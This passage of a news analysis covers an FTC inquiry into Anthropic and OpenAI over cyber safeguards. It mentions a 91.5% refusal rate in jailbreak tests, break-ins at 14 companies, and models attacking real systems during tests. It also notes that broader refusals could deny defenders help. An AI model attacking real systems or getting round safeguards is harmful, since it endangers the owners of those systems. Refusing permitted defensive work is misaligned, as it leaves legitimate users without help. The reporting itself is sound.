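Claims about cyber safeguards are harder to check. The 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reports for Astra's jailbreak tests is probably accurate, so a dispute would be about whether customers took it to mean something broader. A usage policy is an even weaker basis for a deception case, because it doesn't promise that the model will refuse. The break-ins at 14 companies violated the policies, but they don't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI deceived anyone.

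A claim of unfairness would not require a false promise. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". The FTC might take a similar approach. In most of the incidents that brought the companies under scrutiny, models attacked real systems during tests, so the inquiry may have little bearing on customers who misuse a finished product.

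The documents the FTC has requested would let it compare safety promises with conduct, but it has not said it is doing so. In October it was still gathering evidence. Politics may also affect the outcome. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny.

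Anthropic has also said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. If those changes included broader refusals, defenders would lose some of the models' help too. Companies might also publish less about misuse if they expected investigators to use their reports against them. Much of the public evidence on AI-assisted attacks comes from such reports, so the inquiry could leave outsiders knowing less unless the FTC publishes its findings.
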